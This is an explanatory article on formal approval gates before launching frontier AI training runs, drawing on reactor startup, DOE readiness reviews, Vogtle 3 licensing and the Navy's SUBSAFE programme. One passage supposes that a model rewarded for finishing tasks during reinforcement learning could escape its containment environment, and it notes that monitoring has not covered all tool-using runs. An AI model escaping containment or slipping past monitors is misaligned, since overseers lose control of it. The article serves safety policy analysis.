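# Formal authorization gates for launching large AI training runs

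## Why the start of a training run is a point of decision

An authorization gate is a rule that an activity may not begin, or continue past a set point, until named people have reviewed specified evidence and given approval. Nuclear engineers have worked under such rules for decades and need signed approval before starting up a finished reactor. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a similar gate before the large training runs that produce the most capable AI models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which train such models, began to put parts of the idea into practice.

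Most AI safety rules apply when a company wants to offer a finished model to the public. The case for a check before training starts is based on how training works and what can go wrong before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

### What a large training run consists of

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is one continuous effort to adjust the weights using a computing cluster, which is one or more buildings full of specialized chips wired to work as one machine.

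Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training software compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually follows, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the right answer more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of data. Developers don't program the resulting abilities in directly, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that they often fail to foresee them.

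Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Repairing a program usually requires running code, so in RL, unlike in pretraining, the model uses tools while it is still being trained. RL also matters more than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A company that wants to check runs before they start therefore has at least two starts to consider, that of pretraining and that of RL.

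The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its key findings is for xAI's model Grok 4, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. That is about 25 times the 2×10^25 FLOP that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives for OpenAI's GPT-4.

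These numbers mean little until one turns them into chips and money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip for an hour

Assuming chips that peak at 9.89×10^14 operations per second, a cluster that achieves 30% of that peak, and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $187 million. All three values lie within the ranges Denain and Wu assume. On 100,000 chips, the run lasts 39 days. An RL run of the same size would take longer, because chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which uses a smaller share of their peak. At 10% of peak, the cost and duration would both triple. Real runs are in this range or above it. Poleg's *The price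 of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data and puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with wide uncertainty.

Epoch AI found that training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 leading language models released after 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs last about nine months. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a company planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones.

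During a run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume. Checkpoints exist mainly to limit the work lost in a hardware failure to hours instead of weeks. They also let a company pause a run deliberately and resume it later, and they give testers an unfinished model to examine.

Before the final run, companies run experiments at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. By the time a company is ready to launch the final run, it has already spent a good deal on working out what to train, and it has smaller models that it can use to guess how the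 large one will turn out.

### What a launch commits a company to

Belfield describes a frontier run (one at or beyond the scale of the largest so far) as something only a few companies can do, each only once or twice a year. It takes months and occupies a large fraction of the company's computing power. Once it starts, other projects wait for chips and staff monitor the run. RL, testing and product work are scheduled from the date the run starts. Customers and investors may have heard a release date. Rivals probably form expectations too, and set their own schedules by them.

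A company can stop a training run after launch, keep the checkpoint and resume later. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026, when it paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. This was the first time it had halted parts of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But stopping is more expensive after launch. In the example above, 100,000 chips standing idle at $2 an hour each cost $4.8 million a day. Launching also changes who has to make the argument. Before the start, the people who want the run must show that it should go ahead, whereas afterwards somebody worried about it has to persuade the company to interrupt a project that is visibly making progress.

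How much a company loses by stopping a run depends partly on its earlier choices. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to plan as if a run will stay on schedule. They think a well-run company has other useful work ready for idle chips and avoids firm promises about release dates. This is sensible, but it reduces the loss rather than removing it, since that other work is presumably worth less to the company than the run it replaces.

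An obvious objection to putting the check at the start is that a company able to pause at any time could launch, test checkpoints as they appear, and stop when something looks wrong. It would then be judging an actual model, which does not exist at launch. Belfield concedes that people often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even after its release.

The objection is right that a launch review cannot certify the finished model. The review can examine the forecast and the preparations, including whether the cluster is secure, whether the monitoring works, and whether anyone has decided what result would stop the run. These preparations have to be in place before the first dangerous checkpoint, and nobody knows in advance which checkpoint that will be. The objection is weaker for a gate before RL, because by then a pretrained model exists and testers can study it.

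### How harm can come before release

There are three main reasons to think a model could do damage before it is released, and so to doubt that a check at release is enough.

One risk is theft of the model's weights. These are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each checkpoint is another copy to protect, and deleting a model that turns out to be dangerous does not remove stolen copies. In 2024 Belfield judged that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level can probably keep out criminal groups and disloyal insiders, but not the intelligence services of leading states. Companies have tightened security in the two years since, but the weights they guard have also become more valuable.

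The model's own actions are another source of harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk workloads, because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network connections. A model that has learned to find security holes and is rewarded for completing tasks might complete one by escaping the environment meant to contain it. In mid-2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools.

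According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, and rules written for release may miss the risks of that period. Employees may give the model access to internal code and systems, or use it to help develop its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, a software developer's blog, thought that even this short wait would keep AI from improving AI in a loop without review.

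Outsiders can see little of this, so the size of these risks is hard to estimate. The companies now treat risk as beginning before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, deals separately with research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a check at release covers only external deployment.

### Launch gates, release gates, pauses and caps

A launch gate controls whether a training run may start, while a release gate controls whether a company may make the resulting model available, for instance in a product. If a run is authorized but the model fails the release gate, the public never gets the model, but its weights still exist on the company's servers.

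Company policies have mostly focused on release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, the company may not release a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level until its safeguards are sufficient. The policy also requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, but only if those capabilities reach the "Critical" level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared several such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the usual times for evaluation as before deployment, during training and after deployment, and does not include the moment before training starts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one framework for requiring a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that an activity is safe enough, for external deployment but not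 for further development. The reviewers wanted developers to make that argument before building the model.

A launch gate allows each training run once the developer's evidence about it is good enough, whereas a general pause stops a whole class of work, at one company or across the industry, regardless of what a developer can show about a particular run. Someone can favour launch gates and still oppose a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it down and proposes legislation that includes risk assessments and speed limits.

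A compute cap forbids any run above a certain size, however well prepared. People easily confuse it with a compute threshold, which only determines which runs face extra scrutiny. The 10^26 FLOP figure that Belfield discusses is a threshold, so a run above it may still go ahead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, which would be loosened as safety techniques and human abilities improve. In practice, a gate can come to resemble a cap if nobody can produce the evidence it requires.

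### Where the idea came from

Most later work builds on a 2023 proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, a group of 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other research groups. In the procedure they described as "responsible training", the developer tests weaker models before a frontier run, both those from earlier runs and experimental ones built in preparation for the new run. The developer uses the results to try to forecast how the planned model will behave, looking especially for unwelcome traits that grow with scale. The forecast feeds into a training risk assessment. If the results are worrying enough, the developer delays the run. Otherwise training starts, and researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals and can pause the run.

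The developer could use a delay to study why the problem arose, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model than planned. Shevlane and colleagues warned against changes that only improve a model's scores on the available tests without fixing the fault. They also wrote, in a single sentence, that under mature regulation a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

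Belfield proposed putting that last idea into practice in stages. Companies would begin by notifying the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need prior approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield expected this to add little burden because companies plan and check such expensive projects anyway. That seems optimistic, since a company checking whether its investment is safe asks different questions than it would if it were trying to protect the public. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggested a more modest step, in which companies would tell trusted partners or the public the expected dates, compute and capability level of a run before it starts, and how they will monitor it.

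By September 2026, OpenAI, a leading developer, had endorsed the principle in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that structured safety documentation should be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The wording covers reinforcement learning but not pretraining, and "continuing" includes runs that have already begun.

Shevlane and colleagues left open how an authorization gate would work. They defined the frontier only loosely, so it was unclear which runs would need approval. They said that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay a run, but not what evidence would let one proceed. They also did not say who would approve a run, or what would make a developer keep to the conditions of its approval once training began.

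## How a reactor is started, step by step

Nuclear operators work from written answers to the questions that Shevlane and colleagues left open. They follow these answers each time they bring a reactor from shutdown to power after refuelling or an unplanned stop.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is below 1, the chain reaction dies away unless something keeps supplying neutrons. When k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself, which engineers call criticality. When k is above 1, the power rises. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pulling them out of the core raises k. Many plants also dissolve boron, another absorber, in the cooling water. To start the reactor, the crew raises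 k from below 1 to slightly above it, lets the power climb, and brings k back to 1 at the level they want.

*Approach to Critical* (Groh, 1997), a refresher course for operators at the Bruce B plant in Canada, calls startup a reactor's most vulnerable state. It cites a trade magazine's remark that many automatic shutdowns in the United States happened below 10% power, while crews were raising power, testing or coming out of an outage.

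### Before anyone pulls a control rod

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, trains its staff with manuals that describe the whole startup sequence. One of them, the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, describes how a pressurized water reactor, a common type, is started from cold.

The crew first completes its pre-startup checklists and gets the operations supervisor's permission. It then heats the plant without a chain reaction, using the coolant pumps and the fuel's leftover radioactivity to warm the water by about 50°F an hour. The water reaches 557°F after roughly eight hours. The crew must complete one set of checks before the water passes 200°F and another before it passes 350°F. These checks cover emergency cooling, supplies of borated water, the containment building, electrical power and the instruments that trigger an automatic shutdown.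 Someone also inspects the containment for debris that could block its drains or catch fire.

Once the plant is hot, the crew completes a second checklist and then needs separate permission to take the reactor critical. The crew tells the grid dispatcher about the startup and announces it over the public address system. If the breakers that trigger a shutdown have not been checked in the past seven days, the crew checks them now.

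A startup checklist is reliable only if each completed check is properly recorded. Under the NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), written for the first tests of a new reactor model, inspectors confirm the valve line-up (which valves must be open or shut) and check that test equipment is within its calibration period. Staff may use initials, check marks or stamps, provided that inspectors can trace each one to an individual. Small reactors follow the same pattern. At NETL, a university teaching laboratory, the research reactor's manuals require the reactor supervisor to approve the pre-startup checks. Staff must stop if any procedure fails, and they file the checklist afterwards.

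The US Navy's reactor startup procedures are not public. According to DOE's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), an office called Naval Reactors is responsible for all aspects of the Navy's nuclear propulsion, and its headquarters makes every major technical decision, including those about operations. Operators must qualify on a working reactor before they join a ship, and then qualify again on board.

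### Predicting where the reactor will go critical

Before the rods move, someone calculates how far out they should be when the reactor becomes critical. This is the estimated critical position. DOE (1993), in *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training handbook from the US Department of Energy, explains the method. For a given core at a given moment, and with the rods coming out in their normal order, only one rod position produces criticality. The operator finds it by adding up the main influences on k:

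- the state of the fuel, which weakens as it burns;
- the xenon that was in the core at shutdown, less what has since decayed;
- the xenon that has formed since shutdown;
- the difference between the present temperature and the normal operating temperature.

The sum shows how much the rods must contribute, and a graph converts that into a rod position. At a plant with boron in its water, the crew can instead choose a convenient rod position and adjust the boron until the calculated critical position matches it.

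Xenon is the main difficulty in predicting criticality. This fission product absorbs neutrons very strongly and keeps forming for hours after shutdown as iodine in the fuel decays. The amount of xenon therefore rises before it falls, and a prediction made for 6 a.m. may be wrong by noon. In some reactors, xenon can build up enough to prevent criticality even with every control rod out, and DOE advises against attempting a startup in that case.

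That advice can conflict with the need to restart quickly. The University of Missouri's research reactor makes medical isotopes, and its staff want to restart it as fast as they can after an unplanned shutdown. Peters (2022), in *Methodology for Accurately Predicating the Estimated Critical Rod Positions for Hot Startups*, set out to predict whether the reactor could restart immediately and, if so, at what rod position. If it couldn't, the staff would have to refuel the core or wait for the xenon to decay.

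The prediction also tests whether the staff understand their reactor. A large gap between the predicted and actual positions suggests that the core is not behaving as designed. The test only works if the crew writes the prediction down beforehand, because almost any position would be easy to explain afterwards. A developer's forecast of a model's abilities before a training run would serve a similar purpose, though without comparable physics behind it.

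### Approaching criticality

A core that has been shut down for a long time may contain too few neutrons for the instruments to detect. Operators could then pull the control rods past the point of criticality without noticing, and power might already be rising uncontrollably when the first reading appeared. Many reactors therefore have an installed neutron source, so that the instruments have enough neutrons to detect from the beginning.

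The source also makes it possible to measure how close the reactor is to criticality. Suppose it adds S neutrons in each generation. These produce kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on. Once the count has settled, the total is

N = S(1 + k + k² + …) = S ÷ (1 − k)

In a DOE example, a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a neutron level of 2,500 when k is 0.6 and 71,400 when k is 0.986. The count is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so each time it doubles, the gap between k and 1, the critical value, halves. A reactor that starts at k = 0.90 reaches 0.95 after one doubling and 0.975 after two.

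Operators find it easier to plot the inverse of the count, which is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at criticality. In the made-up example below, the reactor starts at k = 0.90.

| Rods withdrawn | Relative count | Inverse count | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.975 |

The inverse counts lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 100%, so the crew should expect criticality with the rods fully out. They could have drawn the same line after the second reading, when most of the approach was still ahead.

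Unlike the plot in the example, real plots curve, mainly because each further inch of withdrawal adds a different amount to k. A rod has most effect near the middle of the core, where neutrons are plentiful, and little at the ends. The detector's position also affects the plot, as does reading the count before it has settled. In a set of readings given by DOE, the count rises from 50 a second to 55 after two inches of withdrawal, 67 after four and 500 after twelve. A line through the first two readings reaches zero at 22 inches, while the full set points to about 13, so a crew that relied on the early line would have overestimated the remaining withdrawal by about nine inches.

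Curves can also bend in the safer direction, so that early projections underestimate the fuel needed for criticality. *Critical Experiment Training at Sandia* (Harms, 2011) describes a class in which students and staff at Sandia National Laboratories approached criticality by adding fuel rods to a tank. After measurements with 836 and 895 rods, the projection from one detector's counts was 1,011 rods. With 989 rods loaded, it had risen to 1,054, and the true figure was about 1,060. Idaho National Laboratory records a similar bend in a plot from the first fuel loading at the Fort St. Vrain reactor, where staff added cans of boron carbide along with the fuel to keep the core safely below criticality.

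A straight-line projection can be more misleading than this. In another of Harms's demonstrations, staff moved two blocks of fuel towards each other. When the gap was three rows wide, the projection from the counts put criticality at 2.7 rows, but at two rows the count had fallen. Closing the gap had squeezed out water, which slows neutrons and so helps them split atoms. The projection was reasonable given the earlier data, but it failed because the loss of water had come to outweigh the effect of moving the fuel closer.

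Operators don't need a perfect projection if they take small enough steps. The Sandia rule was to go about halfway to the projected critical point and measure again. Each halfway step roughly doubles the neutron count. With 895 rods loaded and criticality projected at 1,011, the halfway point was 953, so the staff loaded to 950. The rule became hard to follow near the end because the smallest allowed addition was eight rods. When the class went from 1,047 rods to 1,055, it went more than halfway, and the neutron count nearly quadrupled.

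In a power plant, crews likewise pull the rods in steps and wait after each one for the reactor to settle. DOE puts the usual wait at one or two minutes, but it gets longer as the reactor nears criticality, so crews have to slow down when they may be eager to finish.

The exact moment of criticality is hard to identify. Under the NRC's manual, the crew declares it when the count keeps climbing at a steady rate while the rods are still, which means k is already slightly above 1. The crew then holds the reactor at a tiny fraction of full power and records the rod positions, the boron concentration and the temperature. It can compare these values with the prediction, and the next prediction starts from them.

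### When the prediction is wrong

These steps restrain the crew only because a wrong prediction has consequences. Under the NRC's manual, a crew that reaches criticality with the control rods too far in must fully reinsert all of them, recalculate, add boron and start again. Rods already in the core cannot help much in an emergency shutdown, so the reactor must not run with too many of them inserted.

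Other plants set a band around the predicted position. If the reactor goes critical outside that band, the operators stop, insert the rods and find out why. An early procedure at North Carolina State, *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, set a similar band for critical mass, which it predicted would be 715 grams, plus or minus 50.

A startup at WNP-2, a power reactor in Washington State, on 27 June 1996 shows how the rule works under pressure. The plant's owner, Washington Public Power Supply System, reconstructed the events in *NRC Inspection Report 96-16, Additional Information* (1996), which includes signed statements from the crew. The engineer who made the prediction doubted it from the start because it put criticality much later in the rod sequence than experience suggested. Colleagues repeated the calculation, and three separate attempts agreed. One engineer estimated the effect of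 xenon with a simpler model, found that the result was inconsistent with the main software's, and recommended a further look. The checks that followed missed the cause, and the supervisor accepted the prediction.

All three attempts had used the same software with the same default setting, which did not account for xenon decay during the outage. The supplier had recommended that setting, and the examples in its user manual had the same mistake. The engineers had been careful, but they had mostly tested whether they could reproduce the answer.

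The crew began pulling rods at 3:15 in the morning. At about 6:40 an adviser told the supervisors that criticality was near. One of them, who had just arrived to take over the shift, looked up the prediction. He saw that the rods were still four pages of the pull list away from the earliest position allowed for criticality, and he ordered a halt.

The rule required the crew to stop if criticality "occurs" before the rods reach the minimum position. It had not yet occurred, so after talking to the shift manager, the supervisor resumed the withdrawal to let the crew record the usual readings and prove that the prediction was wrong. The reactor went critical at 7:05, and the crew began inserting the rods seven minutes later. Engineers had found the software error by about 11:00. The next morning, a plant committee reviewed a corrected prediction and approved a restart.

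The plant's own review board saw no safety issue and called the control room's conduct exemplary. The NRC's regional office was much more critical. In *NRC Inspection Report 50-397/96-16 and Notice of Violation*, Brockman (1996) listed several breaches of procedure, found the procedures themselves inadequate, and noted an apparent reluctance among staff to take serious problems to senior managers. Brockman also thought the board's review was too narrow.

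The NRC's argument is stronger than the board's, though the board was right that the approach was slow and that the crew knew what was about to happen. Once the supervisor knew the prediction was wrong, the crew no longer had a reliable understanding of the core, and more log readings were a poor reason to continue. The supervisor wrote much the same in his statement and took the blame for not stopping. The plant changed its rule so that crews must stop as soon as they expect criticality before the band.

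The operator moving the rods did not know the predicted position. An industry guideline recommended keeping it from him, presumably so that he would watch his instruments without a number in mind. The adviser beside him had put his copy of the prediction in a desk and forgotten the figure. Comparing the actual position with the prediction therefore depended on supervisors who were in the middle of a shift change. Afterwards the plant decided to give its operators the band.

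### Raising power in a new plant

After a routine startup, the crew takes the reactor to about 2% power and holds it there while starting a main pump that feeds water to the steam generators. At around 15%, the crew brings the turbine up to speed and connects the generator to the grid. At about 50%, and again at 90% and 100%, the crew calculates the plant's heat output from measurements on the steam side and corrects the neutron instruments if their readings differ.

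Operators bring a new plant to full power more slowly because it has never run before. Even after a readiness review has cleared it for first operation, the owner has to test it in stages. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) divides the startup tests into fuel loading, checks before criticality, first criticality, low power and power ascension. The owner should order the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. Faults found early are also easier to repair, because the fuel has built up few radioactive products.

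During power ascension, the operators raise the reactor to a set power level, or plateau, and run the tests planned for it. Each plateau is a hold point, a planned stop where the operators need a new approval for each further increase. NRC inspectors check that the owner has extrapolated the test results so far and compared them with the plant's predicted performance. The owner must also have judged it "reasonable and prudent" to go on to the next level.

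If test results fall outside the limits set in advance, the owner may have to change the design, ask the manufacturer to explain the difference, or restrict how the plant runs. Under the AP1000 inspection procedure, managers must accept how each deficiency was resolved, and staff must complete any repeat tests. A committee normally reviews the results, with members from the plant, the reactor's supplier and the firm that designed the rest of the plant. NRC inspectors watch only a sample of the tests, at least four per reactor, and may not ask the owner to delay a test until they arrive.

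At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, the programme consisted of more than 40 tests, with pauses at 30%, 50% and 75% of full power, according to Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. In the last test, the operators suddenly cut the plant's electrical load by half while at full power. A transformer fire had delayed testing for about a month. It did not affect the reactor's own systems, but the owner replaced the transformer before continuing.

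### The shutdown that needs nobody's approval

Operators need permission to start a reactor, but not to stop one. If an instrument reading crosses a set limit, the protection system drops the rods into the core by itself. Operators call this a scram, or a trip. NRC design criteria require the system to act automatically and to protect the fuel even if the equipment that controls the chain reaction malfunctions.

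A scram works only if some rods are out of the core and free to fall, so the crew of a pressurized water reactor withdraws a separate group, the shutdown rods, before the control rods. At Sandia, staff raised the safety rods before each measurement.

The automatic shutdown limits change as power rises. Early in a startup, a trip on the most sensitive neutron detectors catches any sudden increase. It would also stop an ordinary climb to power, so the operators block it once the next detectors show that power has passed a set level. At about 10% power, another group of trips switches on automatically, and the operators may then block the remaining low-power trips. Above 39%, losing coolant flow in a single loop is enough to shut the reactor down. Some protection is active at each stage, and the operators cannot choose freely which part to disable.

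A scram can only respond to what the instruments measure. In February 2021, a research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was approaching full power when radiation readings jumped. NucNet's *Unplanned Events* recounts that the reactor scrammed automatically and staff declared an alert. One fuel element had not been latched into place, so too little coolant reached it, and its metal casing failed within minutes. The scram came too late to save that element but left the rest of the reactor undamaged. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022) describes the agency's special inspection, which lasted until March 2022.

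## Readiness reviews and certification before first operation

A crew that starts a reactor after refuelling relies on an earlier judgement that the plant is fit to run. Before a reactor or submarine operates for the first time, or returns to service after a long shutdown, reviewers examine the equipment, the people who will run it and the records on both. The review can take from weeks to years, and the official who signs the approval usually ranks well above the plant's supervisors.

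A new frontier training run resembles a plant's first operation more than a routine startup. The crew of a working plant can predict when the reactor will go critical because it has done so many times under conditions they measured. A developer that trains a larger model than ever, or uses a new method, has no earlier run of that kind and must extrapolate from smaller ones. The cluster may also be new, and its monitoring and security may never have operated together at full scale. A long review is also easier to justify for a rare event than for a weekly one.

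Some starts are routine. When a chip fails and engineers resume a run from its last checkpoint, little has changed, and a full review would waste time. Nuclear rules exempt comparable restarts.

The comparison between reactors and AI training runs is weakest in the standard reviewers apply. Reviewers check a reactor against a design and a safety analysis that engineers have already debated and approved. No AI developer has an equally settled analysis of what its next model might do, so reviewers of a training run would have to judge the analysis as well as the preparations.

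### The Department of Energy's readiness review

DOE owns laboratories, weapons plants and test reactors that the NRC does not license. It hires contractors to operate them and itself decides when they may start. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010), known as Order 425.1D, contains the fullest version of its startup procedure. The order remained in force, with small changes, until the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) replaced it. A companion document, Standard 3006, gives guidance on planning and conducting readiness reviews.

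The contractor first prepares the facility, holds its own readiness review and corrects the problems found. It then sends DOE a memorandum certifying that the facility is ready. DOE's local managers check this claim before they let a federal review begin. They may accept a "manageable" list of open problems if each has a date for its solution. In the order, DOE warns managers against using the review to get ready, so a contractor should identify what is missing before calling in the reviewers.

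DOE then sends its own team. Each member must know the technical area, assessment methods and the facility. No one may review work they are directly responsible for. The leader and other senior members may not come from offices that manage the work unless the authorizing official makes an exception. The leader records each member's qualifications and lack of conflicts of interest.

The order lists 17 core requirements for the team to check. Reviewers look at staff examination results, interview managers and operators, and watch the crew perform demonstrations and drills. They examine test and calibration records for the safety systems and check for unfinished modifications to the plant. They also check that the procedures match the facility as it stands and that staff use only the latest versions. One requirement covers the quality of the contractor's own review, and two more cover the competence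 of DOE's overseers and whether its oversight systems work. Managers who want to skip a requirement must cite a recent independent review that covered it properly.

Reviewers classify each finding as pre-start or post-start. A pre-start finding must be corrected before the facility can operate safely, while a post-start finding concerns a longer-term weakness and can be corrected after startup if DOE has approved a plan. An untested emergency valve would presumably be a pre-start finding, and infrequent refresher training a post-start one. A contractor in a hurry has an interest in having pre-start findings classified as post-start, so Standard 3006 includes criteria for telling them apart.

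To close a finding, the contractor must describe what it did, supply evidence that the work is complete, and explain why the work solves the problem. For pre-start findings, an organization chosen by the authorizing official verifies the closure. The team's final report must contain enough detail for a knowledgeable reader to reach the same conclusion, and members who disagree may record a dissent.

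One official makes the final decision. For a new facility in either of the two most hazardous of DOE's three categories, that official is the Secretary of Energy or a designee. If a DOE manager ordered a shutdown for safety reasons, an official of comparable rank must approve the restart, so a plant manager cannot undo a decision made at headquarters.

Restarts after short interruptions need no readiness review if the crew follows approved procedures for normal operation. Under the 2010 order, a short interruption was one of up to six months for the most hazardous facilities, or up to 12 with special approval, and up to 12 months for the next category. Longer interruptions required a lighter review, which could be as simple as a checklist or nearly as thorough as the full version. To prevent evasion, DOE forbade its managers to create similar reviews under another name.

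### Vogtle 3 and criteria written in advance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. It traditionally issued one licence to build a plant and another to operate it, so an owner could spend billions on a reactor and then face a dispute over whether it could run. A newer procedure combines the two licences, and most disputes now take place before construction. The combined licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion that the finished plant must meet. Under NRC regulation 10 CFR 52.103(g), the owner may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that these acceptance criteria are met. In practice, the owner needs this finding before loading any fuel.

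Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to complete the procedure. Its licence had 398 criteria by the end. The builder sent the NRC a notice each time it satisfied one, and inspectors checked a sample of the work the notices covered.

| Date | Step at Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|
| February 2012 | NRC issues the combined licence |
| 3 August 2022 | NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria |
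| 14 October 2022 | Fuel loading begins |
| 6 March 2023 | First criticality |
| 31 July 2023 | Commercial operation |

The NRC made its finding more than ten years after issuing the licence. Commercial operation began nearly a year later, after a period spent mostly on tests with their own limits and hold points. A launch review for a training run could likewise permit the start while leaving later decisions open.

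The public can challenge a plant before the finding, but only over whether it meets the criteria, not over its design. The NRC must announce the intended operation at least 180 days before fuel loading. Anyone who wants a hearing must then make a credible initial case that the plant has missed or will miss a particular criterion, and show how this would affect safety.

This arrangement protects the owner from new demands at the last minute. It also protects the standard from financial pressure, because the criteria were written years before anybody was paying interest on a finished but idle reactor. However, the finding isn't designed to cover problems that nobody anticipated in the licence, though the NRC can use other powers to deal with them. This weakness would be more serious for AI, because a list of dangerous capabilities written ten years before a training run would be nearly useless.

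The evidence requirements did affect work at Vogtle. In 2021 NRC inspectors found electrical cables for safety equipment too close to other cables, and the builders had to correct them. In February 2022 the owner announced a further delay of three to six months, in part because inspection records for installed equipment were incomplete or missing. The rule did not allow the owner to load fuel and finish the paperwork afterwards, even though the project was already years late and billions of dollars over budget.

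### SUBSAFE

The US Navy created its SUBSAFE programme after the submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during deep-diving trials off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Thresher had just spent nine months in a shipyard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, then the Navy's senior official for ship design, told a congressional committee in 2003 that workers there had tested 145 of its silver-brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found 14% below standard. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints, so more than 400 may have been defective, but it sailed without tests on the rest.

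The Navy's investigators thought a joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine then lost reactor power, and its system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks could not bring it to the surface. Some later analysts have argued that an electrical fault came first. Either way, the Navy could not show that the joints had been sound, because nobody had made the records.

SUBSAFE deliberately covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or let the boat recover if water gets in. These include the hull, the valves and pipes exposed to sea pressure, and the equipment for blowing the ballast tanks. Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor, and weapons have their own safety rules. This narrow scope makes it practical for SUBSAFE to be very strict about what it covers.

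Within the boundary, the Navy accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning a recorded fact about an item's quality, based on an observation, measurement or test that somebody else can verify. An ultrasound reading for a particular joint, signed by the inspector and traceable to the material used, would qualify, but even a very experienced welder's assurance that the joint is good would not. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the work as uncertified, even when everyone involved believes it was done well.

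The Navy divides decisions about certification among three authorities:

- The program manager is responsible for the submarine's cost, schedule and performance.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether any departure from them is acceptable.
- The quality and safety office audits the work and the records to see whether they comply.

Suppose a valve arrives slightly out of specification and a replacement would take four months. The program manager, who would have to explain the delay, cannot decide that the valve is good enough. Engineers under the technical authority may find that it is safe at a reduced depth or after a repair, and the program manager may then choose between those options. The quality office checks that the yard did what the engineers required, though any of these parties can still make mistakes.

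The Navy certifies a new or overhauled submarine before sea trials. Auditors inspect the boat and its records, and the yard has to resolve their findings before certification. The yard and crew then have to maintain the certification. When a worker opens a pipe or removes a fitting inside the certification boundary, the yard or crew starts a record that stays open until they have evidence of proper repair and testing. Crews also inspect the boat at fixed intervals. If the evidence lapses, the Navy can limit how deep the boat may dive.

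Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat from 1915 to 1963, or about one every three years, but that no certified submarine has sunk since SUBSAFE began. The one submarine lost at sea in that time, USS Scorpion in 1968, was not certified.

The record is impressive, but the comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats or happened in wartime. In the 18 years between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher. Designs, training and navigation also improved after 1963, so nobody can say how many boats the certification itself saved. Better evidence comes from a 2005 accident in which USS San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the inner hull held and the boat surfaced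 and returned to port.

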